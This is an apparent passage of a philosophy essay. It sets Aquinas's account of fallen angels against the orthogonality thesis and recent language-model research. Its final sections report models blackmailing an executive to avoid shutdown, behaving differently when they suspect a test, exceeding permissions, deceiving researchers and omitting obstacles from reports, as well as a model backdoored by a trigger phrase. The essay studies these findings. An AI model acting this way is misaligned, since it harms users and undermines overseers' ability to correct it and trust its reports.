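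- **Knowledge of divine secrets.** They have less of this than the good angels, because God reveals to them only as much as is necessary.
- **Knowledge that produces love of God.** They have lost this completely.

Aquinas holds that demons continue to learn, both from experience and from what good angels reveal to them. The evidence forces them to admit some truths against their will, and they sometimes tell the truth in order to deceive. He therefore describes minds that are far more intelligent than any human's and that keep gaining knowledge without becoming kinder.

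Someone who thinks complete knowledge brings good values could reply that the demons' knowledge is incomplete. Aquinas would agree, but he thinks the knowledge they lack comes from grace, so a demon could not acquire it by becoming more intelligent.

He also thinks that the demons will never change their minds, and he explains this by how angels know things:

1. A creature's wanting corresponds to its way of knowing.
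2. Human reason passes from one consideration to another and can arrive at opposite conclusions, so people can give up what they have chosen.
3. An angel grasps things without wavering, as people grasp first principles.
4. An angel's will can therefore go either way before it chooses, but afterwards it holds to its choice for ever.

A woman who has accepted a job may think about the long commute that night and weigh it differently. An angel does not reconsider in this way, because it does not reach its view of things step by step.

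This explanation fits awkwardly with Aquinas's account of the fall. If the angel sinned by not considering a rule, it would seem able to consider the rule later and regret what it did. Aquinas could answer that the choice fixed how the angel would use its knowledge from then on, but that comes close to restating what he was trying to explain. He may have noticed this difficulty himself. Braekman (2023), in *Obstinacy in Suárez's Demonology*, cites Hoffmann's view that Aquinas's final account, in *De malo*, combines the internal explanation with an external one, that God does not give the demons the grace they need to turn back.

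A demon's persistence in its goal resembles Bostrom's goal-content integrity. But Bostrom's agent keeps its goal because it expects that changing it would make the original goal less likely to be achieved, whereas a demon's will does not depend on any such calculation. Aquinas says that the devil still wants what he first wanted, although he no longer believes he can get it. Aquinas compares the devil to a man who still wishes to commit a murder but has lost the power to do it.

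In both accounts, greater intelligence can make a bad goal harder to correct. A more intelligent version of Bostrom's agent is better at defending its goal, and Aquinas's angel cannot reconsider its choice because its way of knowing is superior to ours. The agent's initial goal therefore matters a great deal.

### Rival explanations of the demons' obstinacy

Voluntarists could not easily use Aquinas's explanation. If Lucifer's will could turn to evil while his thinking was sound, it is not obvious why it could not turn back. Hoffmann (2020), in *Necessary (and Free?) Obstinacy*, reports that several Franciscans attributed the demons' obstinacy to something God does. Olivi thought that God binds their will to evil, Scotus that God causes their excessive self-love, Peter Auriol that God gives them a habit of wickedness, and Ockham that God causes them to hate him.

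Two other thinkers avoided both approaches. Henry of Ghent attributed the demons' obstinacy to the sheer force of their will. Durand of Saint-Pourçain, a Dominican, said that God had decided it and offered no psychological explanation.

The Franciscan explanations are uncomfortable because they make God a cause of continuing evil. But they arise from a real problem. If good thinking cannot keep a will good, bad thinking cannot keep it evil either, so something else must keep the fallen angels' wills evil.

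Scotus seems to have accepted part of this consequence. *The Angelic Will*, which sides with Aquinas, reports that on Scotus's view the demons committed many mortal sins before they became obstinate, and could have repented after each one. The Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez (1548–1617) also read Scotus and Durand as holding that even obstinate demons can sometimes act well. Braekman explains that Suárez thought this was a contradiction, since a will fixed on evil is not free to do good. Suárez added that a good act requires a good motive and that demons do everything for a bad end, so on his view a demon would do wrong even in returning a lost purse.

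The charge of contradiction is not conclusive. Suárez himself reports that, according to Scotus, the demons still have the power to do good, but a vehement malice keeps them from doing it. Similarly, a man may be able to forgive his brother even if it is certain that he never will.

The early Christian theologian Origen had gone much further and was known for teaching that the demons would eventually return to God. Jerome reports that Origen said they might first have to live as human beings. Augustine and Jerome both rejected this teaching, and Augustine relied mainly on biblical passages about eternal fire. Of all these positions, Origen's is closest to the hope that any intelligent being will eventually reform. But in Jerome's report the demons return because they have been punished and are willing to return, not because they have become more intelligent.

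### Jagannathan on angels and chatbots

The philosopher Dhananjay Jagannathan taught a university seminar on angels and demons and later wrote two essays that apply the subject to AI. In the earlier one, *On angels, demons, and artificial intelligence* (2024), he argues that angels are useful to think about because they are intelligent and very unlike us, so a theory of intelligence that covers them cannot assume that only human beings and similar creatures have minds. Following Aquinas, he holds that intelligence consists in understanding the natures of things, and that there is no mind without a will to direct it.

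Chatbots resemble angels in that they produce a complete answer almost at once, without the labour of working it out. Aquinas even held that angels only imitate the sounds of speech, rather than really speaking to people. But an angel understands what it communicates. Jagannathan argues that a language model understands nothing, because it only recombines what people have written, and that it has no purposes of its own. He compares its output to an echo in a cave, where the rocks are not speaking.

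Jagannathan's later essay, *demonic possession and artificial intelligence* (2025), discusses how demons were supposed to manipulate people, rather than using them as a model of a hostile superintelligence. A demon could act on a person's imagination, making her see something that was not there and act on it. Her action would be hers because she chose it, but also not hers because someone else had arranged what she believed. Jagannathan thinks that phones, social media and AI-generated text are weakening people's hold on the truth in a comparable way. He says he finds the alignment problem, that of giving AI the goals we intend, interesting as a fan of science fiction.

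The concern about manipulation is reasonable, and it is compatible with the concern about bad goals, which Jagannathan's first essay gives little reason to dismiss. Even if he is right that a language model has no intellect or will in Aquinas's sense, Bostrom's thesis requires neither. Jagannathan himself accepts that artefacts and institutions have purposes without pursuing them as a living thing does. If a purpose of that sort guided the port machine, the villagers would still lose their homes.

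### Where the comparison with AI fails

Aquinas denies that any demon is evil by nature. He says a fox is sly by nature because it is inclined towards particular goods, such as food, and seeking them can involve harm. But anything with an intellect is inclined towards the good in general, so it can become evil only through its own choice. A paperclip maximiser would be more like the fox, because it would have had its bad goal from the start. The story of the angels is therefore a poor guide to how a machine might come to have such a goal.

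In his early commentary, Aquinas preferred the view that the angels fell at the very moment God created them. He later argued in the *Summa* that this was impossible, because whatever a thing does in its first instant comes from its maker. If a leg is defective from birth, it limps from the start because of whatever produced it. Since God cannot cause sin, the devil must have been good at first. Engineers, however, can cause a machine to behave badly, so by Aquinas's reasoning they are responsible if it does so from the moment they switch it on.

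Aquinas's explanation of why the fallen angels' will stays bad does not carry over to AI systems. It depends on a mind that has its concepts from the beginning and sees everything relevant in one act. A system that learns from examples and revises its plans as new data arrive is closer to a human knower, and its developers can retrain it. If such a system did keep a bad goal, Bostrom's explanation would be more likely, that the system had worked out that it would be less likely to achieve the goal if the goal were changed.

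## Modern arguments that moral knowledge would motivate a superintelligence

Some modern philosophers think that anyone who judges an act wrong must have at least some motive to avoid it. On this view, no mind could be quite like Aquinas's demons, who know a great deal about right and wrong but are not made better by that knowledge. If these philosophers are right, and a superintelligence would know which acts are wrong, a more intelligent port machine might want to spare the village even if nobody had built it to.

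Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), examines a version of this argument that he finds in the work of the mathematician Olle Häggström:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A superintelligence would know them.
3. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what it morally ought to do.

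### Realism, internalism and their weaker forms

Premise 1 states moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks about them. If clearing the village is wrong, it would be wrong even if everyone approved of it.

Some weaker views keep part of this. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) mentions quasi-realism, on which moral statements can be true or false in a minimal sense but not in a more robust one. One reader of the forum post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* suggests that moral truths are real but differ between species, so lions would have a different morality from ours. The argument depends on truths that apply to any intelligent agent, but a machine could learn a species' moral truths without being subject to them, as a zoologist learns how lions treat each other.

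Premise 3 is a strong form of motivational internalism. Conditional internalism says that moral judgement motivates people who meet some further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. A severely depressed man who judges that he ought to visit his mother, but feels no inclination to go, is a problem for the strong form but not for conditional internalism. Many internalists also think that other motives can outweigh the moral one. Externalists deny any necessary connection between moral judgement and motivation, and say people who act on their moral judgements do so because they also want to do what is right.

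Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true, 65.35% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88% towards anti-realism. They were more evenly divided on motivation, with 41.18% for internalism and 44.80% for externalism.

But the argument needs both views. If specialists held the two views independently, about 27% of these specialists would hold both. The real figure is probably lower, because Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists. Judging by Dung's figures, the survey also didn't distinguish between forms of internalism, and he says many researchers accept only a weaker one.

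### Whether a superintelligence would know what is right

Premise 2 looks safe, since a superintelligence would be better than people at finding things out. Today's language models already know a lot about ethics. *Artificial Persons* (2026) says that they could comfortably pass a graduate examination on the major systems of moral philosophy, and that rewording a case changes their judgements less than it changes those of typical human subjects. But the paper does not conclude that the models have the full capacity to form judgements and restrain their actions in the light of moral norms. An examination mostly tests whether a candidate knows what philosophers have said and can apply it.

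Bostrom considers the possibility that some moral facts would motivate anyone who fully understood them. He replies that full understanding might require a faculty that planning does not. A flawless planner could lack that faculty, much as a tone-deaf engineer can design an excellent concert hall.

This reply protects the orthogonality thesis but weakens it somewhat. If moral facts motivate anyone who fully understands them, no possible agent can fully understand them and be indifferent to them. That rules out a large part of the space of minds, including every paperclip maximiser that has mastered ethics in this sense. It might also rule out the most dangerous minds, because an agent that wants to outwit people has to predict them, and people act partly on their moral beliefs. If predicting people well required fully understanding the moral facts, any agent able to outwit us would also have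 a motive to treat us well.

That last step is doubtful. An atheist can predict when a devout neighbour will fast without sharing the neighbour's faith. The port machine likewise needs to know what the villagers consider unjust, which is a fact about the villagers, whether or not they are right. And a sufficiently powerful machine might not need to predict their reactions at all. So if moral facts motivate, Bostrom concedes a great deal, but most of the agents he worries about may still be possible.

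### Whether it would mean what it said

Dung accepts strong internalism for the sake of argument but denies that it gives any protection. He considers amoralists, people who understand morality very well in theory but do not care about it. An example would be a professor of ethics who writes fine papers and gives his students wise advice but never feels any pull to follow it.

Strong internalists usually accept that there could be such a man, but deny that he is sincerely making moral judgements. When he says that he ought to repay a loan, he may mean only that other people would call this obligatory, or he may not fully grasp what "ought" means. Dung concludes that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement and does not predict how anyone will behave. Dung does not find this comforting. A superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips,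 and strong internalism would imply only that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

An internalist could object that a machine like this doesn't know the moral truths, so it is not the superintelligence that premise 2 describes. But premise 2 seemed plausible only because knowing the moral truths appeared to mean answering moral questions correctly. If it also means being moved by those truths, a defender of the argument has to show that intelligence also produces this motivation. The argument just assumes that it does, so Dung's objection seems to me decisive against it, though a different argument might connect intelligence with motivation.

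*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) gives a reason to think that some machines could never make sincere moral judgements. A courtroom recording and a witness can both produce the sentence "The defendant was at the scene", but only the witness has a duty to tell the truth, which she can keep or break. The paper argues that a system that only maximises an objective is like the recording, however well it imitates someone who follows norms. Even if this is correct, a trained system may not be that kind of system.

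### From some motivation to good behaviour

The numbered argument's conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because even strong internalism sets no minimum strength for the motive. Weaker forms of internalism support the conclusion less, since a superintelligence might not be psychologically normal, or another motive might outweigh its moral one.

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, thinks that an AI might come to share our values by discovering the same moral truths. But she argues that this will not happen if developers keep the AI under forced control, because an autonomous agent will not willingly follow norms that people use to suppress its autonomy. Her objection assumes that other motives, such as resentment, can override moral motivation, which would be impossible if knowing the moral truth were enough to make any agent act on it.

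Even a superintelligence that acted morally might not spare us. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which requires maximising the balance of pleasure over suffering. A superintelligence that acted on it would have reason to convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise that would devote almost all of the accessible universe to this purpose and leave the Milky Way for us, but a superintelligence strictly committed to the theory would presumably refuse.

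None of this shows that a superintelligence would behave badly. *Meta-ethics and AI* points out that a person can intend to keep a promise out of duty while having little desire to keep it, and that a machine might form moral intentions similarly. An externalist can add that developers might succeed in giving a machine a lasting desire to do what is right, in which case its good behaviour would result from their work rather than follow automatically from its intelligence.

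### How far Aquinas would agree

Universal internalism applies premise 3 to every possible agent that makes moral judgements. On this view, as on Aquinas's, motivation does not always depend on a desire the agent happens to have. Aquinas, unlike Hume, holds that judging something good engages a desire that comes with having a will.

Aquinas, however, holds that people always will something because it appears good in some respect, while internalists hold that people have some motive to do whatever they judge morally right. The first claim could be true even if the second is false. A thief might see some good in everything he wants and judge honesty morally right, yet have no motive to be honest.

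Strong internalists usually explain the connection between moral judgement and motivation by what it means to make a moral judgement, whereas Aquinas explains it by the nature of the will, which he believes God created. So if a person's knowledge fails to move her, the internalist has to say that she is not sincerely judging. Aquinas can allow that she knows the general truth but is not applying it, as with the adulterer, or that she is not attending to it.

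Neither internalism nor Aquinas's account of the will rules out the paperclip maximiser. The internalist can say that it makes no sincere moral judgements, and Aquinas can say that it has no will, but in either case it still makes paperclips.

### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to using the orthogonality thesis to argue that AI could wipe out humanity. They reconstruct the argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

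The word "intelligence" in the premise about control means general intelligence, a greater degree of the kind people have. People can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing. The word in the orthogonality thesis means instrumental intelligence, which takes a goal as given. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

The obvious repair is to use instrumental intelligence throughout. Müller and Cannon reply that a purely instrumental system would not be dangerous enough. A chess program that considers only moves on the board cannot threaten anyone, however well it plays. To become a threat, it would have to consider more than the board, just as a general who sees the whole battlefield can decide to lose a battle to win the war, while a foot soldier only works out how to follow his orders.

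Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary, very powerful Go program. According to those who fear such systems, it could work out that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent, that it cannot win if someone switches it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet it apparently could not conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that it should avoid stabbing its opponent because this would hurt her. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it could reach the first set of conclusions but not the second.

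Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that it need not stop there. The program could consider every one of these thoughts, but considering a claim does not mean accepting it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept a false claim, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Häggström argues that for a program that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so the claim that killing everyone has negative utility would be false for this program if the number of wins stayed the same.

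This seems hasty, since the program could understand what people mean by such words. Häggström gives a better answer by imagining that the program learns that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or would leave less pleasure and more suffering in the world. It could accept that this was true and still carry on, because its goal is to win at Go. The general's flexibility doesn't count against this reply, because she gives up the battle for a goal she already has.

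Müller and Cannon consider whether an AI might see that its goals are wrong but lack the motivation to change them. They reply that this would be a substantial new assumption, and that anyone who made it would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. They are right that the assumption needs a defence. But it looks more like a description of one of the agents that are possible under the thesis than a replacement for it.

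### Whether reflection would change the goal

Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. For example, someone whose parents raised her to count grains of sand could realize that this was a waste of her life.

Dung answers with the argument for goal-content integrity and suggests two reasons why people are different. One is that our final goals are basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we never revise. This seems unconvincing, because hunger strikers overrule their drive for food. The other is that training may fix an AI system's final goals independently of its reasoning, while human goals may not form that way. This is more plausible, though it depends on how the system was trained.

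The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximiser could not see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström replied that a machine that switched would have had a different goal all along, something like making paperclips until a worthier goal turned up. He later admitted that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal, which is the point in dispute.

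The assumption would be false if what Häggström calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order" were true. This is the claim that there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn, and that learning them would compel the agent to act accordingly. It is stronger than the conclusion of the numbered argument, which is only that the agent would have some motivation. Häggström doubts the Tall Order but does not think anyone can rule it out.

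He concludes that the possibility of moral convergence is a reason to lower an estimate of the danger but not to ignore it. For example, someone who thinks the Tall Order is as likely to be true as false, and that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if it is false and zero if it is true, should put the overall risk at 10%.

Häggström credits Armstrong with the idea that an agent whose goals shift as it reflects might have several possible stopping points. This lies between the orthogonality thesis, which suggests that almost any goal could be a stopping point, and the Tall Order, which suggests that there is only one. In that intermediate case, developers would have less freedom to choose a machine's eventual goal, and would need to start it with a goal that led to a good one.

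### Railton on moral learning

Dung thinks that critics of the orthogonality thesis need to show that having or learning certain abilities requires certain final goals. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, comes closest to offering such an argument. He proposes that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically may have a "root connection". If the two kinds of learning depend on each other, removing one would damage the other, whereas designers could remove ethics without loss if it were a separate component added to a finished intelligence.

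As part of his evidence, Railton cites research showing that psychopaths have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to foresee bad outcomes, even for themselves, contrary to their popular image as brilliant and controlled. He also describes how infants have to model the people around them to predict their world. By the age of three or four, children will question an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or causes needless harm.

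He accepts that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful. But they exploit communities that other people have built, and he thinks building and sustaining such a community is closer to the ultimate aim of AI research. For example, self-driving cars that pooled their data would learn safe driving much faster than cars that each kept its own data private for strategic advantage.

Dung replies that moral understanding need not bring moral motivation. This answers only part of Railton's case, because Railton defines ethical sensitivity as a capacity to detect *and respond appropriately to* what matters ethically. If general intelligence depended on that capacity, a superintelligence would usually have more than theoretical knowledge of ethics.

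The evidence does not establish that moral knowledge would motivate a superintelligence. In psychopathy, some common cause in the brain might impair attention and moral concern separately, and a machine need not share that cause. The argument about communities supports cooperation among their members, but robbers also cooperate with each other. A group of port machines could share everything they learned and still clear the village. Railton's hypothesis concerns what is likely by default, so it allows that a cruel superintelligence is possible, and a single one would not refute it.

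Dung also offers some evidence on the other side, which is that developers can use reinforcement learning to make a system very good at maximising almost any reward, even a pointless one. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving endlessly in circles. Dung leaves open whether training on such a wide range of rewards could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence, and whether his point extends to systems trained in other ways.

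### The popular case

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as a brilliant, widely read person can care mostly about heroin. But he thinks intelligence and goals normally diverge that far only when something forces them to, a view he calls the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". In the terms of *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, he accepts the claim about what is possible but rejects the stronger claim about what to expect in practice.

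His main reason is that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. He credits it with wider sympathy, the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He also describes the Second World War as a huge test of the orthogonality thesis. He considers most of the professors who sided with the Nazis second-rate, with Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions. He argues that the Allies attracted many of the best scientists partly because their cause was better.

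This is weak evidence about machines. Many of the scientists who fled the Nazis were Jewish, and they did not need exceptional intelligence to see why they should oppose Hitler. The people whom education improved also already had some concern for others, which learning could extend to strangers. An agent with no such concern might learn the same history without coming to care about anyone.

*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* offers a more explicit argument. It argues that more intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs, so if there are moral truths, these agents will tend to have more true moral beliefs. Because moral beliefs constrain final goals, a superintelligence will probably be moral. The paper notes that the blogger Bentham's Bulldog had made a similar argument in 2023.

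This version does not require every moral judgement to motivate, so a single amoralist would not refute it. Its weakness is that several tendencies together may not make its conclusion probable. One reader pointed out that each tendency might be slight and that other influences might outweigh it. An AI could also be able to overpower humanity long before it was intelligent enough for the tendencies to have much effect. Another reader distinguished between believing that some objectively privileged system forbids an act, believing that the act is wrong, and deciding not to do it.

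People who find the argument persuasive sometimes appeal to Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. They expect any sufficiently intelligent mind to see that this indifference is silly, and that caring only about paperclips is silly too. But anyone who says a superintelligence would give up such a preference is assuming that it would be reasonable in a fuller sense than Bostrom's "intelligence" implies.

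Aaronson has since become more receptive to the other side. In a later post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as they did and ought to update his views. He also announced a debate with Soares on the orthogonality thesis. His earlier post argues, without relying on moral realism, that systems like ChatGPT may have no single goal. A future AI might have partial or changeable goals, and he thinks that if one of them were the pursuit of wisdom, the AI would not turn us into paperclips. Such an AI would already have a goal other than making paperclips, and its developers would have to find out whether their training had actually produced that goal.

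## What current AI models show about capability and values

Nobody can yet test what goals a superintelligence would pursue, but researchers can test existing language models. The results bear mainly on question (d), whether the more intelligent systems people build tend to have better goals. They also bear on the other three questions, as long as we distinguish a model's moral judgements from its conduct.

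### Whether larger models judge more as people do

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save when it can't save everyone. An earlier experiment had collected 40 million answers from people around the world. Takemoto varied nine factors, including how many people were at risk, how old they were and whether they were crossing legally. He calculated how strongly each factor affected each model's choices, then measured the distance between those nine numbers and the equivalent numbers for people.

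Larger models were closer to people. The distance is roughly proportional to S^−0.10, where S is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. A model ten times larger is about 21% closer, and halving the distance takes a model about 1,000 times larger. Models that reason at length before answering also came closer, especially the small ones.

This is only modest evidence on question (a), because Takemoto measured agreement with the average judgement of mostly Western participants, not moral knowledge. The nine factors include physical fitness and social status. If people tend to save the fit and the high-status, a model that ignored both would count as further from human judgement, though many people would call that an improvement.

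Other tests give different results. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) used a theory that traces moral judgements to a few basic concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty. Across all the major providers, larger and more capable models differed more from the study's single human sample. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored models' explanations on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to following abstract principles, and found that model size made very little difference. So whether more capable models judge more as people do seems to depend on the test, and none of these tests shows which judgements are correct.

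### Whether preferences become more coherent

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer A or B, and the researchers swapped the order of the options to cancel out any habit of picking the first one.

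They then looked for a single set of scores that would predict each model's choices. Every outcome x gets an average score μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted chance that the model prefers x to y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

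The scores predicted choices more accurately in more capable models. Circular preferences, which Taylor expects more intelligent agents to remove, fell below 1% in the largest models. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

Coherent preferences need not be good ones, since a paperclip maximiser would be perfectly coherent. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues calculated these rates from curves fitted to many forced choices, in which GPT-4o could not refuse to rank lives. The figures may therefore be a poor guide to how it would distribute medicine. Some results were more reassuring. For example, more capable models were generally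 less inclined towards outcomes in which an AI gained power by force.

The models' preferences also grew more alike as capability rose. The researchers hypothesize that this happened because the models learned from overlapping training data. The ranking of lives by nationality suggests that the models are converging on something other than the moral truth that some people expect intelligent minds to reach.

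An experiment by Mazeika and colleagues bears on question (c). They described futures in which a model's present preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked the model to rank those futures. Larger models were less accepting of big reversals. This pattern in stated preferences resembles Bostrom's goal-content integrity, but the researchers say it does not show models actively resisting changes to their values.

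### Whether models act on what they say is right

In 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a stress test of 16 models from several developers. In the best-known scenario, a model manages email for a fictional company and learns from the messages that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then tried it anyway. Explicit instructions against such conduct made it less common but did not stop it.

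This may not be a case of knowingly doing wrong, because a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its action. A strong internalist would add that the model never sincerely judged blackmail to be wrong. Even if so, as with Dung's amoralist, the harm to the executive would be the same. At the least, the test shows that a model can state the relevant moral rule, apply it correctly to the case and still break it.

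The scenario was artificial, and it left the model few other ways to avoid being shut down. In one variation, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 first consider whether it was being tested. The model blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

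A milder gap between words and choices appears in ordinary moral dilemmas. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* reports that some models justified low-stage choices with high-stage moral reasoning, much as a person might talk about universal rights while choosing whatever keeps them out of trouble.

Later models have done better on some tests of conduct. OpenAI built one such test to find out whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without the released product's safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In a later update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

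These results are relevant to question (b) but do not settle it. A model that breaks a rule it has just stated may still have had some motive to keep it, as internalists would expect of anyone who sincerely accepted the rule. Another model may keep the rule only because its training rewarded compliance.

### Whether training can change values and leave ability intact

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were clearly bad, including claims that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

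In a comparison version, the training examples contained the same flawed code, but the user had requested it for a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone can't explain the result. The misalignment seems to have depended on the assistant appearing to deceive someone.

Another version learned to write flawed code only when the request contained a particular phrase. It then gave bad answers to unrelated questions when the phrase was present and almost never otherwise. This is perhaps the most relevant result for the orthogonality thesis, because both kinds of answers came from one network, with the same size and training.

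Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and about 99% of their answers were coherent. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

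Training can also move a model's values in a direction its developers prefer. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly using profiles from US census data, and trained a model to share the assembly's preferences. The model's political bias fell, and the change carried over to scenarios outside its training.

Together these experiments support the claim that equally intelligent systems can have better or worse values, at least at the level of 2025 models. They do not show that ability stays wholly intact, since a model can lose some ability and still give coherent answers, and one that has practised writing flawed code may have become a worse programmer. They also cover a small range of goals. Someone who believes in moral convergence can still argue that a much more intelligent system would recognise bad training and reject it.

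The experiments count against a simple version of orthogonality in which a developer can adjust each value separately. Betley and colleagues trained a model in one narrow habit, and its conduct worsened on many subjects. In these models, values seem to come in clusters, so some combinations may be much easier to produce than others.

### What successive releases show

OpenAI's releases in 2026 offer a rougher kind of evidence, because the company compares each model with an earlier one:

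- **GPT-5.6 (July).** In its system card, a report on a model's tests and risks, OpenAI described a meaningful improvement in cybersecurity skills. The model was also more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended on coding tasks.
- **GPT-6 Astra (September).** OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls this the most capable model the company had broadly released, and better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour.
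- **GPT-6.1 Astra (withheld).** OpenAI had planned to launch this model in October. As Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, explains, it was supposed to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. But in internal tests it deceived researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.
- **GPT-6.2 Astra (November).** According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work.

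Capability rose throughout, while conduct got worse, then better, then worse again, ending roughly where it had been in September. This is a short record from a single company, which chose the tests and changed some of them over that period. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that every gain in intelligence improves values.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra suggests one way greater capability can make conduct worse. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had regressed on honesty about its own actions and on asking for permission. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that it had also become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence helps an assistant with hard tasks, but may lead it to break a rule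 when that rule is the only obstacle. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation.

Mowshowitz is less impressed by the good results than OpenAI is. He already considered GPT-6 Astra misaligned, and he expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he thinks unchanged scores mean developers are losing ground. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If models behave better when they think they are being tested, as Claude Opus 4 did, a more capable model could score higher without being better aligned.

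In a later post, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes the model as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom. He says it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is close to Aquinas's distinction between cleverness and prudence, although Mowshowitz is partly complaining about misunderstanding, which Aquinas would not count as a fault of the will.

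### Why a correlation would not be enough

Even if every new model had behaved better than the last, this would not show that intelligence improves values, because newer models usually receive more safety training as well. For example, OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's better conduct to changes ranging from the choice of its initial training data to the grading of its answers during reinforcement learning. Astra therefore differs from GPT-5.6 Sol in both capability and alignment training, and comparing the two models cannot separate the effects of each.

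Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, argue that safety training is the main reason more capable models are now closer to human moral intuitions. They point out that capable models without this training, or with it removed, do not show the same alignment. This makes their explanation plausible but not conclusive. Training can destroy good conduct, but it doesn't follow that differences in training explain why large models agree with people more than small ones do.

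Takemoto tried to deal with the problem statistically by allowing for differences between model families and using release dates as a rough measure of improvements in training methods. Size still mattered, and adding the release date did not improve the fit. But 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to appear. Release dates also don't measure how much safety training each model received. Where possible, Takemoto chose versions that developers had trained to follow instructions or hold conversations, so his results provide little evidence about the effect of size without that training.

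A cleaner test would vary size and alignment training separately. For example, a laboratory could produce nine models by training three sizes on the same text and then giving each size three kinds of further training: one that rewards good conduct, one that teaches only skills, and one that rewards bad conduct in a safely contained setting.

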